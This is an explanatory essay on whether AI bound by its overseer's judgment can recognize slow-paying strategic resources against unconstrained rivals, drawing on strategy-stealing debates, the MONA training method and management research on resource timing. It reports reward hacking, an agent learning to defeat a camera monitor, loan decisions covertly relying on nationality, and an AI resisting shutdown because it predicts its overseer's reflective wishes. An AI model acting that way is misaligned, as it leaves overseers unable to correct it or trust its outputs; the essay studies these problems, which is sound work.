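# Can AI Limited by Its Overseer's Judgment Recognize Valuable Resources in Time?

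## The question and the argument behind it

Many proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) require the system's actions to satisfy the judgment of an overseer, which can be a person or a group. Suppose such an AI could start work today on a technology that will prove decisive but takes five years to develop. Its overseer sees no use for the plan, so the AI spends the budget on something else. A competing AI with no overseer starts at once and finishes in year five. If the first AI's overseer approves the plan in year three, the first AI finishes in year eight, and only the competitor has the technology for the three years in between.

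The story raises a general question about overseer-limited AI, meaning AI that gives a resource no more weight than its overseer does, or would with the help available. Can such an AI recognize valuable resources early enough to compete with rivals that have no such limit? A strategic resource is anything that improves later prospects against rivals, including skills, positions and reputation as well as money and equipment. The concern is under-acquisition, which means acquiring less of a resource than its later worth would have justified, given what someone could have known at the time. Missing a resource whose value nobody could have foreseen doesn't count, because that is bad luck and is little evidence about the overseer's judgment.

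The worry developed on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI do what people intend. It began as an objection to an optimistic argument.

### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

Suppose an unaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. We can divide the humans into 99 groups that each control 1%. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect to end up with 1% of the total, so humans together should expect to keep 99%.

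Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action, and a rule then divides a prize of 1 among them, with no negative shares. The division may also depend on a fact X that no player knows. The game is symmetric, so if the players trade places and keep their actions, they also keep their shares. For any whole number k above 1, if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows everyone else's policies, it has a policy that gets it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X is. Setting k = 100 gives the 99% case.

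In the proof, the majority copies the opposing coalition's strategy. It splits into k − 1 teams, each the size of that coalition, and any spare players act as they like. Each team draws its actions at random from the same distribution the opponent uses, so by symmetry each team has the same expected share as the opponent. These k equal shares cannot add up to more than the whole prize, so the opponent expects at most 1/k and the majority gets the rest. The teams do not have to coordinate with one another, which helps because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

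For overseers with poor foresight, the important words are "whatever X turns out to be". Taylor's preceding post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, explains them with an invented example. In ten years the sun will turn either green or blue. People disagree about which, so some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. Someone may be rich under a green sun and poor under a blue one, so a single number can't describe their power. An AI can still protect a user who has no opinion, without either of them forecasting the sun's color. If 60% of all the panels people buy absorb green light, the AI puts 60% of the user's panel budget into green and 40% into blue, and the user then generates the same percentage of the world's energy in either future.

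The theorem guarantees the majority only a share in proportion to its size. It is also tight. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the step from Taylor's games to the real world. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long run, a group of humans of similar size has a counterpart that wins them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, and "stealing" a strategy here means playing one that a rival could have played. This looks easy with money, since an aligned AI can follow the unaligned AI's plan exactly and send the proceeds to a different bank account. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, restates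 the idea with a utilitarian competing against a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes whatever utilitarians want.

The influence has to be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it. A paperclip maximizer can commit early to building factories that are useful only for making paperclips. This difference makes the overseer's job harder than the rival's in one respect. The paperclip maximizer can value any resource by the number of paperclips it will eventually yield, while the overseer has to judge how useful the resource will be across purposes that nobody has settled.

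Christiano does not claim to have a clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default, to be tested by looking for ways it can fail. The post lists eleven, three of which bear on overseers' foresight. The most important, in Christiano's view, is that humans may learn to build smart AIs but not aligned ones, in which case "build a really smart AI" is a good strategy only for someone who shares the AI's goals. Second, if an AI takes its values from what a particular person wants, a rival can change that person's mind instead of defeating the AI. For an overseer-limited AI, talking the overseer out of a resource could work as well as seizing it. Third, people care about many things besides the distant future, and those who care about it less than the average actor will have less say in it. Christiano expects this to give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing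 the basic dynamics.

Carlsmith adds a case from the far future, in which "locust-like" value systems want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something could not copy them without burning it too. A commenter on the talk raises the possibility that a race to launch space probes early would disadvantage people who want to reflect first, which is closer to the problem of slow overseers.

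### Wei Dai's objection

An overseer can lose to unaligned AIs by failing to notice which resources are valuable. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments under Christiano's post, after pressing for a description of what the aligned AI would actually be doing. Christiano answered that it would pursue the kinds of resources the user thinks are valuable, without drawbacks the user would consider serious. Wei Dai asked what happens if the user fails to realize that a certain kind of resource is valuable, such as control of strategic locations, reputations, or useful technologies that take a long time to develop. An AI that leaves the user to work out what to pursue today for the sake of later goals would be competing with unaligned AIs whose long-term planning is superhuman. Wei Dai called this a "seemingly very obvious" way for strategy-stealing to fail and wondered whether Christiano had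 forgotten to list it.

The objection reflects a broader complaint about corrigible AI, which accepts and assists correction by its overseer. People make all kinds of mistakes compared with an ideal strategist working toward their goals. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs can take advantage of the mistakes. One such mistake is failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy, in which case the AI can't steal it. Wei Dai thought it unjustified to treat strategy-stealing as the default until someone explained how an AI could be both corrigible and competitive.

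This would break Taylor's proof at the step that requires every human team to draw its actions from the opponent's distribution. Suppose that distribution includes "start the five-year technology now", but a team's overseer sees no use for the technology. The team then cannot make the move, even though it has the money, the engineers and the site. The proof needs the two sides to be equal in both what they own and what they will actually do, and here they are equal only in what they own.

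### The argument in four premises

Wei Dai's objection is a few sentences in a comment thread. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. The overseer's valuations cap the AI's: the AI gives no resource more weight than the overseer does.
2. Overseers undervalue long-horizon resources, those that pay off only after many years.
3. An AI that misses such a resource early cannot make up the loss cheaply later.
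4. Rivals without the cap see more of what will matter, and the overseer-limited AI cannot simply copy them.

Therefore the overseer-limited AI falls behind.

Premise 1 describes a design choice, and current practice is already close to it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the oversight of highly capable AI "bottoms out in human judgement" today, because human judgment informs the main methods of training models to behave well. The paper also describes humans as fast becoming the weak link as AI outputs grow longer, more complex and more strategically optimised. Two test questions in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how writing about AI affects the alignment of models trained on it, show how deference can put an AI at a disadvantage. In one, an AI has found an improvement to itself that would make it more competitive with rival systems. The answer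 counted as aligned is to report the discovery to the oversight team and wait for a review, even though the delay might weaken the AI's position. In the other, rival AIs are gaining resources and influence, and the AI has found a legal but ethically questionable way to catch up. The aligned answer is to decline, because competing for relative standing is not part of its purpose. Both answers seem right for an assistant, but an AI that gave them in every contest would depend entirely on its overseer to notice when a contest mattered. How much the overseer's judgment limits the AI depends on the kind of deference, since an AI may follow what its overseer approves now or what the overseer would want after more thought.

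Premise 2 is that overseers underrate distant payoffs more often than they overrate them. If they made both errors equally often, they would waste a good deal of money, which is a different problem. It also matters a great deal whether overseers all miss the same things. In the example of the hundred equal parties, suppose that one resource decides everything and that its holders, including the unaligned AI, divide the future equally. If all 99 human groups build it, the AI gets 1%. If only nine do, the AI gets 10% and humans still keep 90%, though the other ninety groups have nothing. If no human group builds it, the AI gets everything. So a few perceptive overseers would be enough to spare humanity as a whole most of the loss, at least in this toy case. The danger is a blind spot that nearly everyone shares. The argument is harsher for any particular overseer-limited AI, because other people's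 foresight does not help it.

On premise 3, the opening case assumed that three years of hesitation set a party back exactly three years. The setback might be smaller if the latecomer can buy the finished technology or learn from the competitor's mistakes, or larger if early resources help to gather later ones. After twenty years, a party that grows by 20% a year will hold more than twice as much as one that started with the same amount but grows by 15%. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) proves a related theorem. An aligned AI gives humans resources that a misaligned one would keep for its own goal. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the human share drops to a baseline level or below as soon as any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. That is far worse for humans than Taylor's proportional share, because growth compounds. The theorem concerns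 misaligned goals, not slow recognition, but compounding would widen a gap from either cause.

The argument depends more on the second half of premise 4 than on the first. If copying is easy, it hardly matters that rivals see further, as the solar panels illustrate. Taylor had already noted that a player must know something about the other coalitions' strategies to copy them, and that in the real world the right action also depends on the player's own circumstances, such as its location. The player must therefore copy a way of turning circumstances into a plan, and Taylor found it unclear how to infer that from another agent's behavior. In reply to Wei Dai's objection, Christiano said that an overseer who expects the rivals' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather the same ones. Wei Dai countered with the example of a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human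 can tell that the opponent is taking up better positions on the board, but can use this knowledge only by handing every move to another chess engine.

No one has watched an overseer-limited AI compete for a decade against an unaligned one, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from business history. Managers have often had to judge, years ahead and while facing competitors, what a technology or skill would be worth, and researchers have compared those judgments with what happened. This evidence mainly concerns whether people in charge undervalue things that take a long time to become useful (premise 2) and whether those who start late can catch up without giving up too much (premise 3). It is much less informative about premise 4, because people ran the competing companies too. Premise 1 needs a different kind of inquiry because designers can change it. An AI that explains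 to its overseer why a resource will matter may raise the overseer's valuation, and with it the cap. Advice can therefore loosen premise 1 while the overseer still makes the decision, although an overseer who cannot check the advice may be deciding in name only.

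## What it means for an AI to be limited by its overseer's judgment

An AI can follow its overseer's orders, its overseer's approval, or a prediction of what its overseer would decide after more thought. These lead to different decisions when a resource is slow to pay off. Suppose the AI has worked out that a technology will be decisive, but the technology won't be usable until ten years after work on it starts. The overseer has never thought of building it. After reading a one-page proposal, the overseer would call it a waste of money, but after three months of study with good advisers, would want work to start at once.

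### Three designs that share the overseer's foresight

Christiano described three designs on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. An imitation learner takes the action its overseer would tell it to take. An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would approve of most. A narrow value learner takes the action its overseer would prefer, given what the overseer is currently trying to do. For example, if the overseer is trying to fix a bug in a program, the narrow value learner helps fix that bug without introducing new ones.

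The imitation learner can carry out only plans the overseer would have thought of. The approval-directed agent can also consider other plans, but it acts on one only if the overseer would rate it highly. The narrow value learner can correct errors that the overseer would recognize as errors. As Christiano describes it in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, it would not switch to very different goals for the coming months just because they served the overseer's long-term values better. An ambitious value learner would make that switch. It tries to learn what someone wants from the distant future, and it could go on pursuing that after the person's death. It is not overseer-limited, but its designers would have to teach it human preferences on subjects where people are unsure and contradict themselves.

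In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano concedes that the imitation, approval and narrow-value designs "only have as much foresight as the user", meaning the overseer. The same limit makes these designs tolerant of mistakes. Even an AI with a crude picture of its overseer can predict that the overseer would object to murder or manipulation. A flawed AI of this kind will probably keep asking what to do, which gives the overseer a chance to correct it.

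How much narrow value learning limits an AI depends on how narrow the aims are. Christiano gives the example of a machine choosing a move in chess. Its user may have preferences about the move (castling looks best), its consequences (don't lose the bishop), the game (win it) and the effects of winning (people will respect the research team). Christiano found it unclear where along this range the important differences lie. People clearly have the broad aim of acquiring resources and influence. Christiano argues that a narrow value learner could pursue this aim with all its ingenuity while people kept control of what it gained. In that case, the AI would use its own knowledge to decide which technologies count as resources. In the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing post, Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to mean very narrow preferences when arguing that such AIs are safe, and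 much broader ones when arguing that they can compete.

### Giving the overseer AI help

Christiano replied that the three designs do not aim to surpass their overseer, and that the AI that people deploy would learn from an overseer much smarter than a person. Each design is a candidate for the distillation step of a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person works with several AI assistants on questions that none of them could answer alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to reproduce the group's judgments with less computation, by imitating the group, seeking its approval or learning its values. Copies of the new AI serve as assistants in the next round. Christiano expects the final overseer's valuations to reflect everything unaligned AIs know about useful resources. This is a much stronger claim than that a person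 judges better with help from assistants.

Overseers do not have to match the AI's speed. Christiano accepts that someone may need a few days to evaluate a decision the AI makes in seconds, and suggests that overseers could delegate some of the work to people they trust. A delay of days, or even three months, is small compared with a lead time of ten years. But no overseer can spend three months on every proposal, so someone or something has to identify which proposals deserve that much time.

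### What the overseer says now and would say later

An overseer's preferences-as-elicited are what they say or approve now, while their preferences-on-reflection are what they would want after enough thought and information. In the test case, the overseer opposes the technology now but would favor it on reflection.

Christiano called this the most important distinction to clear up in the exchange with Wei Dai, and said that corrigibility concerns preferences-on-reflection. *Corrigibility* (2017), an earlier post by Christiano, lists things an AI should help people do, such as "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". People can want this without knowing which resources will help them, or even whether they are still in control, so an AI that consulted only their present opinions could not reliably help them achieve it.

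Issa Rice, another commenter, pointed out that the purpose of reflection is to let people change their minds, so an AI that acts on the later opinion will often displease the person it works for today. Christiano answered that the real target is people's "actual preferences". He said an idealized process of reflection is the best mechanism we can hope to find for capturing them, though it could fail, for example by making the person selfish.

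Wei Dai raised a more serious problem. A corrigible AI should let people switch it off, but an AI guided by preferences-on-reflection might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its overseer would on reflection want it to keep running. It would then resist the overseer's attempt to switch it off. Christiano replied that people may want to enforce corrigibility always, as a safeguard, even where they would not prefer it on reflection.

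That safeguard leaves slow projects open to cancellation. An AI that predicts what its overseer would conclude after reflection could start the ten-year technology, but if it also accepts every correction, it could not prevent the overseer from cancelling the project. An overseer who still holds the original opinion has ten years to find the project and stop it. So even if the AI's prediction is correct, it needs the actual overseer to change their mind at some point.

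### Understanding a plan and checking it

Rice listed six senses in which a preference can be short or long. Besides the amount of reflection, two of them matter for slow resources.

Christiano uses "short-term preferences" to mean preferences about what happens soon, based on all of its consequences, however distant. An overseer can therefore have a short-term preference for work on a technology to begin this month because of what it will make possible in ten years. An AI that serves such preferences need not neglect resources that are slow to pay off, provided the overseer sees why they matter. The term can also suggest preferences about the next few weeks that ignore everything later. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected that an AI serving preferences of that kind would give people candy and junk food, since on reflection they do like the taste.

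The other sense concerns whether the overseer can understand a plan or only evaluate it. Rice calls a plan understandable if a person can follow the reasoning without AI help, and evaluable if the person has some procedure for judging the reasoning with AI help. Wei Dai drew the line slightly differently. In his version, someone who understands a plan grasps the reasons for it themselves, perhaps after an AI has explained them, while someone who evaluates a plan takes part in a procedure that returns a score and may never grasp the whole.

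The case for the ten-year technology might rest on four hundred linked claims about materials, markets and rivals. Assistants would check each claim, other assistants would check how the claims fit together, and the overseer would receive a favorable score. The overseer could still refuse, but would have no independent way to tell whether the score was wrong. Wei Dai, who had argued that an AI can't steal a strategy its overseer doesn't understand, saw no competitive alternative. Christiano did not adopt Rice's terms, and described a human with AI help as only one hypothesis about how to capture preferences-on-reflection.

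The table applies each kind of limit to the test case.

| What the AI follows | Would it start the ten-year technology? |
|---|---|
| The overseer's orders (imitation) | No. The overseer has never thought of it. |
| The overseer's approval of a one-page proposal | No. The overseer would call it a waste of money. |
| The overseer's current aims (narrow value learning) | Only if the AI has learned a broad aim such as acquiring resources. |
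| Preferences-on-reflection | Yes, if the AI predicts the reflection correctly. The overseer may still cancel it. |
| An assisted overseer who must understand the plan | Yes, after the three months of study. No, if the case is too complex for anyone to learn. |
| An assisted overseer who need only evaluate the plan | Yes, if the procedure returns a favorable score. |

### What obedience costs

An AI might also avoid its overseer's mistakes without the overseer's help, by inferring from many orders what the overseer wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when this succeeds. In its model, a human and a robot (the paper's word for any autonomous system) want the same outcome. Each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights,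 but the robot has to infer them from the orders. The human is "noisily rational", meaning they order each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β). When β is close to zero, the human almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, the orders are nearly random.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the expected value of its actions minus that of the human's orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it does no better than the human's own choices. A robot that averages over the possible weights, given the orders so far, and picks the best action for that average never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, if its model of the human is right. It does strictly better unless the human always gives the best order. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available.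 An erratic human has more to gain from such a robot eventually, but teaches it more slowly because each order carries less information.

Suppose an overseer orders either a slow project or a quick one every year. The slow project is worth 10 to the overseer and the quick one nothing, but one order in five is a mistake. An obedient robot earns 8 a year on average. A second robot knows the error rate but starts with no idea which project the overseer prefers. Each order for the slow project multiplies the odds that the overseer prefers it by four, and each order for the quick project divides them by four. If the first two orders are for the slow project and the third is for the quick one, the odds are still 4 to 1, so the robot refuses the third order. This robot averages about 9 in the third year and approaches 10 in the long run.

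A wrong model of the human can reverse the result. Suppose that in 30% of years the quick project is the valuable one, for a reason that the overseer can see but the robot's model leaves out. The overseer still gives the right order four times in five, so the obedient robot earns 8. The second robot receives orders for the slow project in 62% of years, concludes that the overseer always prefers it, and builds it every year, earning 7. The second robot would still earn more than the obedient one if the hidden reason applied in fewer than 20% of years.

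Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than obedient robots. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than obedient ones, so designers should err toward including too many features. Milli and colleagues also describe how a robot can detect that its model is incomplete. A robot that uses the weights most likely to have produced the orders should be willing to follow almost any first order. It can therefore obey for a trial period and record how often its model agrees with a first order. If the model often disagrees, it is probably missing features, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than without the test, and robots with complete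 models did just as well.

Learning from orders can correct an overseer's random mistakes, but it helps little if the mistakes all point the same way, because the robot will mistake the bias for a preference. The human in the model knows what matters and errs at random. In a changed version of the example, the slow project is worth 10 every year, but the overseer underrates distant payoffs and orders the quick one four times in five. A robot that treats mistakes as random will conclude that the overseer prefers the quick project, build it every year and earn nothing. An obedient robot will earn an average of 2 a year, from the orders the overseer gets right. To do better, a robot would need independent evidence that its overseer is biased. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational and point to work on agents with false beliefs or plans that change over time.

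### Letting the overseer supply all the foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method developed at Google DeepMind that deliberately limits an AI to plans whose value its overseer can see. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacking takes several steps, with early actions making later ones harder to judge. An overseer may not notice this, so the method removes the AI's incentive to do it.

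Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding its actions. At each step, the AI learns to choose the action that makes one of these totals as large as possible in expectation:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- MONA: r₀ + A₀

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards one and two steps later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A₀ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, which the overseer makes without seeing the results. MONA replaces all later rewards with this estimate.

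Suppose starting the ten-year technology gives a reward of −1 this year, 100 in year ten, and zero in between. With yearly steps and γ = 0.95, the value of starting under ordinary reinforcement learning is about −1 + 60 = 59, so the AI starts. Under MONA, the value is −1 + A₀, where the overseer supplies A₀. If the overseer sees no use for the technology, A₀ is zero and the AI doesn't start, even though it could have predicted the later reward.

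Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback:

- **Coding.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned the higher training score, but its programs did worse on separate, more thorough tests. MONA's programs did better on those tests despite a lower training score.
- **Loan decisions.** The same kind of model rewrote applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, decisions came to depend on nationality despite a monitor that penalized any mention of it. With MONA they did not, and the model scored about as well as it could have without that information.
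- **A toy grid.** A simple agent pushed blocks toward a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to defeat the camera, and MONA's did not.

The grid also shows what happens when the overseer has poor foresight. Farquhar and colleagues began with perfect approval and added random noise. As the noise grew, the one-step agent did the job less reliably. Letting the agent plan over more steps restored its performance but moved it closer to the unwanted behavior. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without that behavior. Designers can therefore make up for an overseer's weak foresight by restoring some of the AI's own, with some loss of safety. A technology that takes a long time to become useful would need a long horizon. If the AI may plan only three years ahead, it can't consider a benefit in year ten, so the project still depends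 on the overseer's approval. Random noise is also an easier test than an overseer who consistently gives one kind of technology a zero.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder but later saw that it was brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. An AI trained this way can still outperform people, since judging a plan is easier than devising one. But it has no incentive to learn strategies that nobody can recognize as good, whether or not they are. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures were still fairly easy to catch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) says that AIs that look only one step ahead are often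 corrigible but perform worse, and that MONA makes up only part of the difference.

Much therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the most restrictive version, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. The ten-year technology would then be approved only if the overseer could build it. In a looser version, used in the coding and loan experiments, the overseer asks how useful the action is if the AI continues the work. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this will often be the right choice. The overseer could also commission a research team or open a prediction market, where people bet on how a plan will turn out. That seems the best fit for slow technologies, because the team or the traders may know things the overseer doesn't. But the overseer then has to trust them. In the loan task, traders might correctly predict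 a high score without mentioning that it came from nationality.

Other versions play the plan out, in a simulation or in reality, and base the approval on the result. This lets the AI benefit from foresight that nobody else has, but it also brings back the original problem. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its score as the approval, the decisions came to depend on nationality again. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge a plan by how good it looks beforehand. With a ten-year technology, the overseer has little choice, since the result is a decade away.

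MONA also leaves the AI with a reason to make its next action look better than it is. An overseer who asks for an explanation before approving may learn why the technology matters, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make this one-step deception more likely.

### What developers currently allow

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values because instructions do not cover every situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A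 new subsection of the Model Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend, which is closer to narrow value learning than to literal obedience. OpenAI also wants models to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which favors plans that users can understand over plans they can only approve.

The rules are stricter about resources for the AI itself. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbade models to pursue aims such as accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI also explains, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, that benefiting humanity is not a goal for models to pursue on their own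 initiative. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly gives high priority to not undermining human oversight and tells Claude not to seek power in unauthorized ways.

Under such rules, a user can ask for a ten-year research program, and a model can recommend one. But if the model valued the program more than its user did, it would have to argue for the program and wait, even if it correctly predicted that the user would be glad to have the technology in ten years.

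## What makes a resource strategically valuable, and why timing matters

How much an AI loses by arguing and waiting depends on how it can get the resource. It loses little if the resource will still be on sale next year at a fair price, but it may lose a good deal by waiting a year if the only way to get the resource is to spend ten years building it. Management researchers have studied this difference since the 1980s because firms trying to get ahead of competitors have the same problem.

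### When the price already includes the future

*Strategic Factor Markets* (Barney, 1986) looks at what a strategy costs as well as what it earns. A strategic factor market is where firms acquire the resources that a strategy requires. Suppose a harbor site will bring its owner 100 in profit because no other site can take large ships. If every shipping firm knows this, the firms will bid against one another until the site costs about 100. The winner gets a monopoly on large ships but is no richer, because it paid about as much for the site as the site will earn. To profit, a firm has to buy the site for less than it will prove to be worth. That can happen only if the seller and the other bidders expect less from the site than the buyer does, which means the buyer is either better informed or lucky.

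A firm that already owns the site made its gain when it got the site for less than 100, even if it now seems to have an advantage without having outguessed anyone. By using the site, it gives up the chance to sell it for 100. Barney argues that firms with unique resources, few competitors or cheap capital are also special cases of differing expectations. He therefore advises firms to study their own skills, which might give them better expectations than their rivals. Studying the competitive environment won't, because rivals can study it too.

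In *More on Strategic Factor Markets*, Foss (2006) found the argument "irritatingly obvious" in hindsight but thought bargaining power must matter as well. A later paper, also titled *Strategic factor markets*, makes a related objection. Suppose the site is worth 100 to a firm that already has a fleet of large ships and 60 to everyone else. The others stop bidding at 60, so the firm with the fleet pays between 60 and 100 and makes a profit even though everyone agrees on these values. One could still ask how the firm got its fleet so cheaply.

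An overseer who is slow to judge a resource's value can often rely on its market price. Even an overseer who knows nothing about harbors can see that harbor sites sell for 100 and let the AI pay that much, because the price already reflects other buyers' foresight. Suppose instead that a site costs 20 today, because few people see its worth, and will cost 100 in three years, when everyone does. An overseer who takes three years to see it pays 80 more than a rival who bought at once. This loss is real but limited if a similar site is still for sale. The resources that matter most for the argument against overseer-limited AI are therefore those whose worth people do not yet agree on, because the price has already risen by the time they agree.

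### Resources without a useful price

A price can also mislead, because it reflects only the uses that buyers have thought of. A disused mine shaft might be on sale for 10, its value as storage. An engineer works out that it could house a new kind of underground battery. The battery would bring in 150 and require 30 for equipment and 20 for a grid connection, so the shaft is worth up to 100. The seller's price is still reasonable, because nobody has ever put such a battery in a mine and buyers have had no basis for a higher bid.

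This situation is common in business. *Managing Firm Resources* quotes the management scholars Lippman and Rumelt, who consider "unpriced specialized resource combinations" central to management and strategy. The worth of a resource in an untried combination is whatever remains after subtracting the cost of everything else, so the estimate is sensitive to errors in the revenue forecast. If the battery brings in 100 instead of 150, a third less, the shaft is worth only half as much. If it brings in 60, the shaft is worth no more than it was as storage. A firm with 100 resources can also form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, most of which nobody has tried. People often find the good ones by chance, usually when they already own one of the pieces, so a battery maker is more likely than a farmer to notice that a mine could become a power station.

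No judge, human or AI, can look up the answer in such cases. An AI can consider far more of the 161,700 groups than a person can, which helps if the difficulty lies in thinking of the right one. But when nobody has tried a combination, there are no results to learn from, so the AI has to reason from similar cases as a person would, and it may learn more from a small trial that keeps the choice open than from further analysis. The overseer could check the AI's valuation of the harbor site against the market, but that check doesn't work for the mine shaft. The market price is 10 and the AI's estimate is 100, and the gap is the same whether the AI has found a bargain or made a mistake, so an overseer who trusts prices will turn down the purchases that offer the largest gains.

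### Resources that firms have to build

Some resources have no price because nobody can sell them. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) objected that Barney had assumed a market for everything a strategy needs, including corporate reputations. They asked whether a scholar can buy a reputation for good work. They also quoted the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that people who have to pay for trust already doubt what they are getting. Firms can hire workers, but the workers have to learn the firm's own methods on the job.

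Dierickx and Cool compare such a resource to the water in a bathtub. The water level is the stock, such as a firm's technical know-how. Research spending flows in through the tap, and know-how leaks out as it becomes obsolete. A firm can adjust its spending at any moment, but it has to sustain that spending for long enough to change the stock.

In a published reply, Barney argued that this extended the original model instead of limiting it. Firms can compare the cost of accumulating a stock with its eventual worth, just as they compare a purchase price with what they expect to earn. Dierickx and Cool accept that the argument carries over. If every firm foresaw how much loyal dealers would be worth, they would all start courting dealers now and compete away most of the gain. Foresight therefore matters whether firms buy or build, but the two differ when a firm recognizes the need late. A buyer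 can pay the higher price and have the resource tomorrow, while a builder has to wait or pay to build faster.

Some stocks are hard to build quickly because they have what Dierickx and Cool call time compression diseconomies, meaning that the same total effort achieves less when a firm squeezes it into a shorter time. For example, business students may learn less in one year than in two, even if the school doubles everything except the time. Dierickx and Cool also tell a joke in which a British lord explains to an American that a lawn like his takes good soil, fine seed, daily watering and weekly mowing, kept up for five centuries.

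A stock has asset mass efficiencies if having more of it makes it easier to add to. Firms with a lot of research know-how are often better placed to make the next breakthrough, and a firm setting up dealers in a new region may find that getting started is the hardest part. Interconnectedness means that one stock grows faster when the firm has plenty of another. Many new products begin as customers' suggestions, so a firm may find it harder to build technical know-how without an extensive service network whose staff hear those suggestions. An overseer who neglects the service network because it makes little money may not realize that the research depends on it.

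Stocks erode, which can help latecomers, because a leader whose know-how quickly becomes outdated has to keep spending to stay ahead. But a leader's stock can be hard to copy, partly because even its owner may not know exactly what produced it.

### What a late start costs

A simple formula shows how time compression raises costs. Suppose a firm builds a stock of size K over T years, adding an equal amount, K/T, each year. Suppose also that a year's work costs the square of the amount built, because crowding more work into a year makes each part of it more expensive. The total cost is then T × (K/T)² = K²/T.

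If K is 12 and the firm has six years, it builds 2 a year at a cost of 4 a year, for a total of 24. If it recognizes the need three years late and still wants the stock by the original date, it must build 4 a year at a cost of 16 a year. The total is then 48, twice as much.

| Years late | Years left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 72 |
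| 5 | 1 | 144 |

The first year of delay adds 4.8 to the cost, and the fifth adds 72. A firm that starts three years late and refuses to spend more than 24 can either build a stock of about 8.5 by the original date, 71% of what it wanted, or take the full six years and finish three years late. On this curve, an overseer who takes another three months to think adds little to the cost unless the deadline is already close.

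Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky (2007), in *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, formally model firms competing to develop a resource. In their model too, faster development costs more because extra effort brings diminishing returns. Yet they find that a lasting competitive advantage doesn't necessarily lead to superior performance. The table suggests one possible reason. A firm that spends 144 to be ready in one year has overpaid unless being ready then is worth at least 120 more to it than being ready in six years.

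Real projects sometimes get more expensive when people hurry them. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, mention the Pentagon, whose builders worked around the clock during the Second World War and spent $63 million against a budget of $35 million. Their data cover large construction projects in India, including steel plants, canals and airport terminals. The median project took two and a half years, and one in ten took ten years or more. Firms had some control over how long projects took. When Indian banks cut their lending after audits that began in 2015, the firms that depended most on the affected banks finished existing projects sooner and started fewer new ones.

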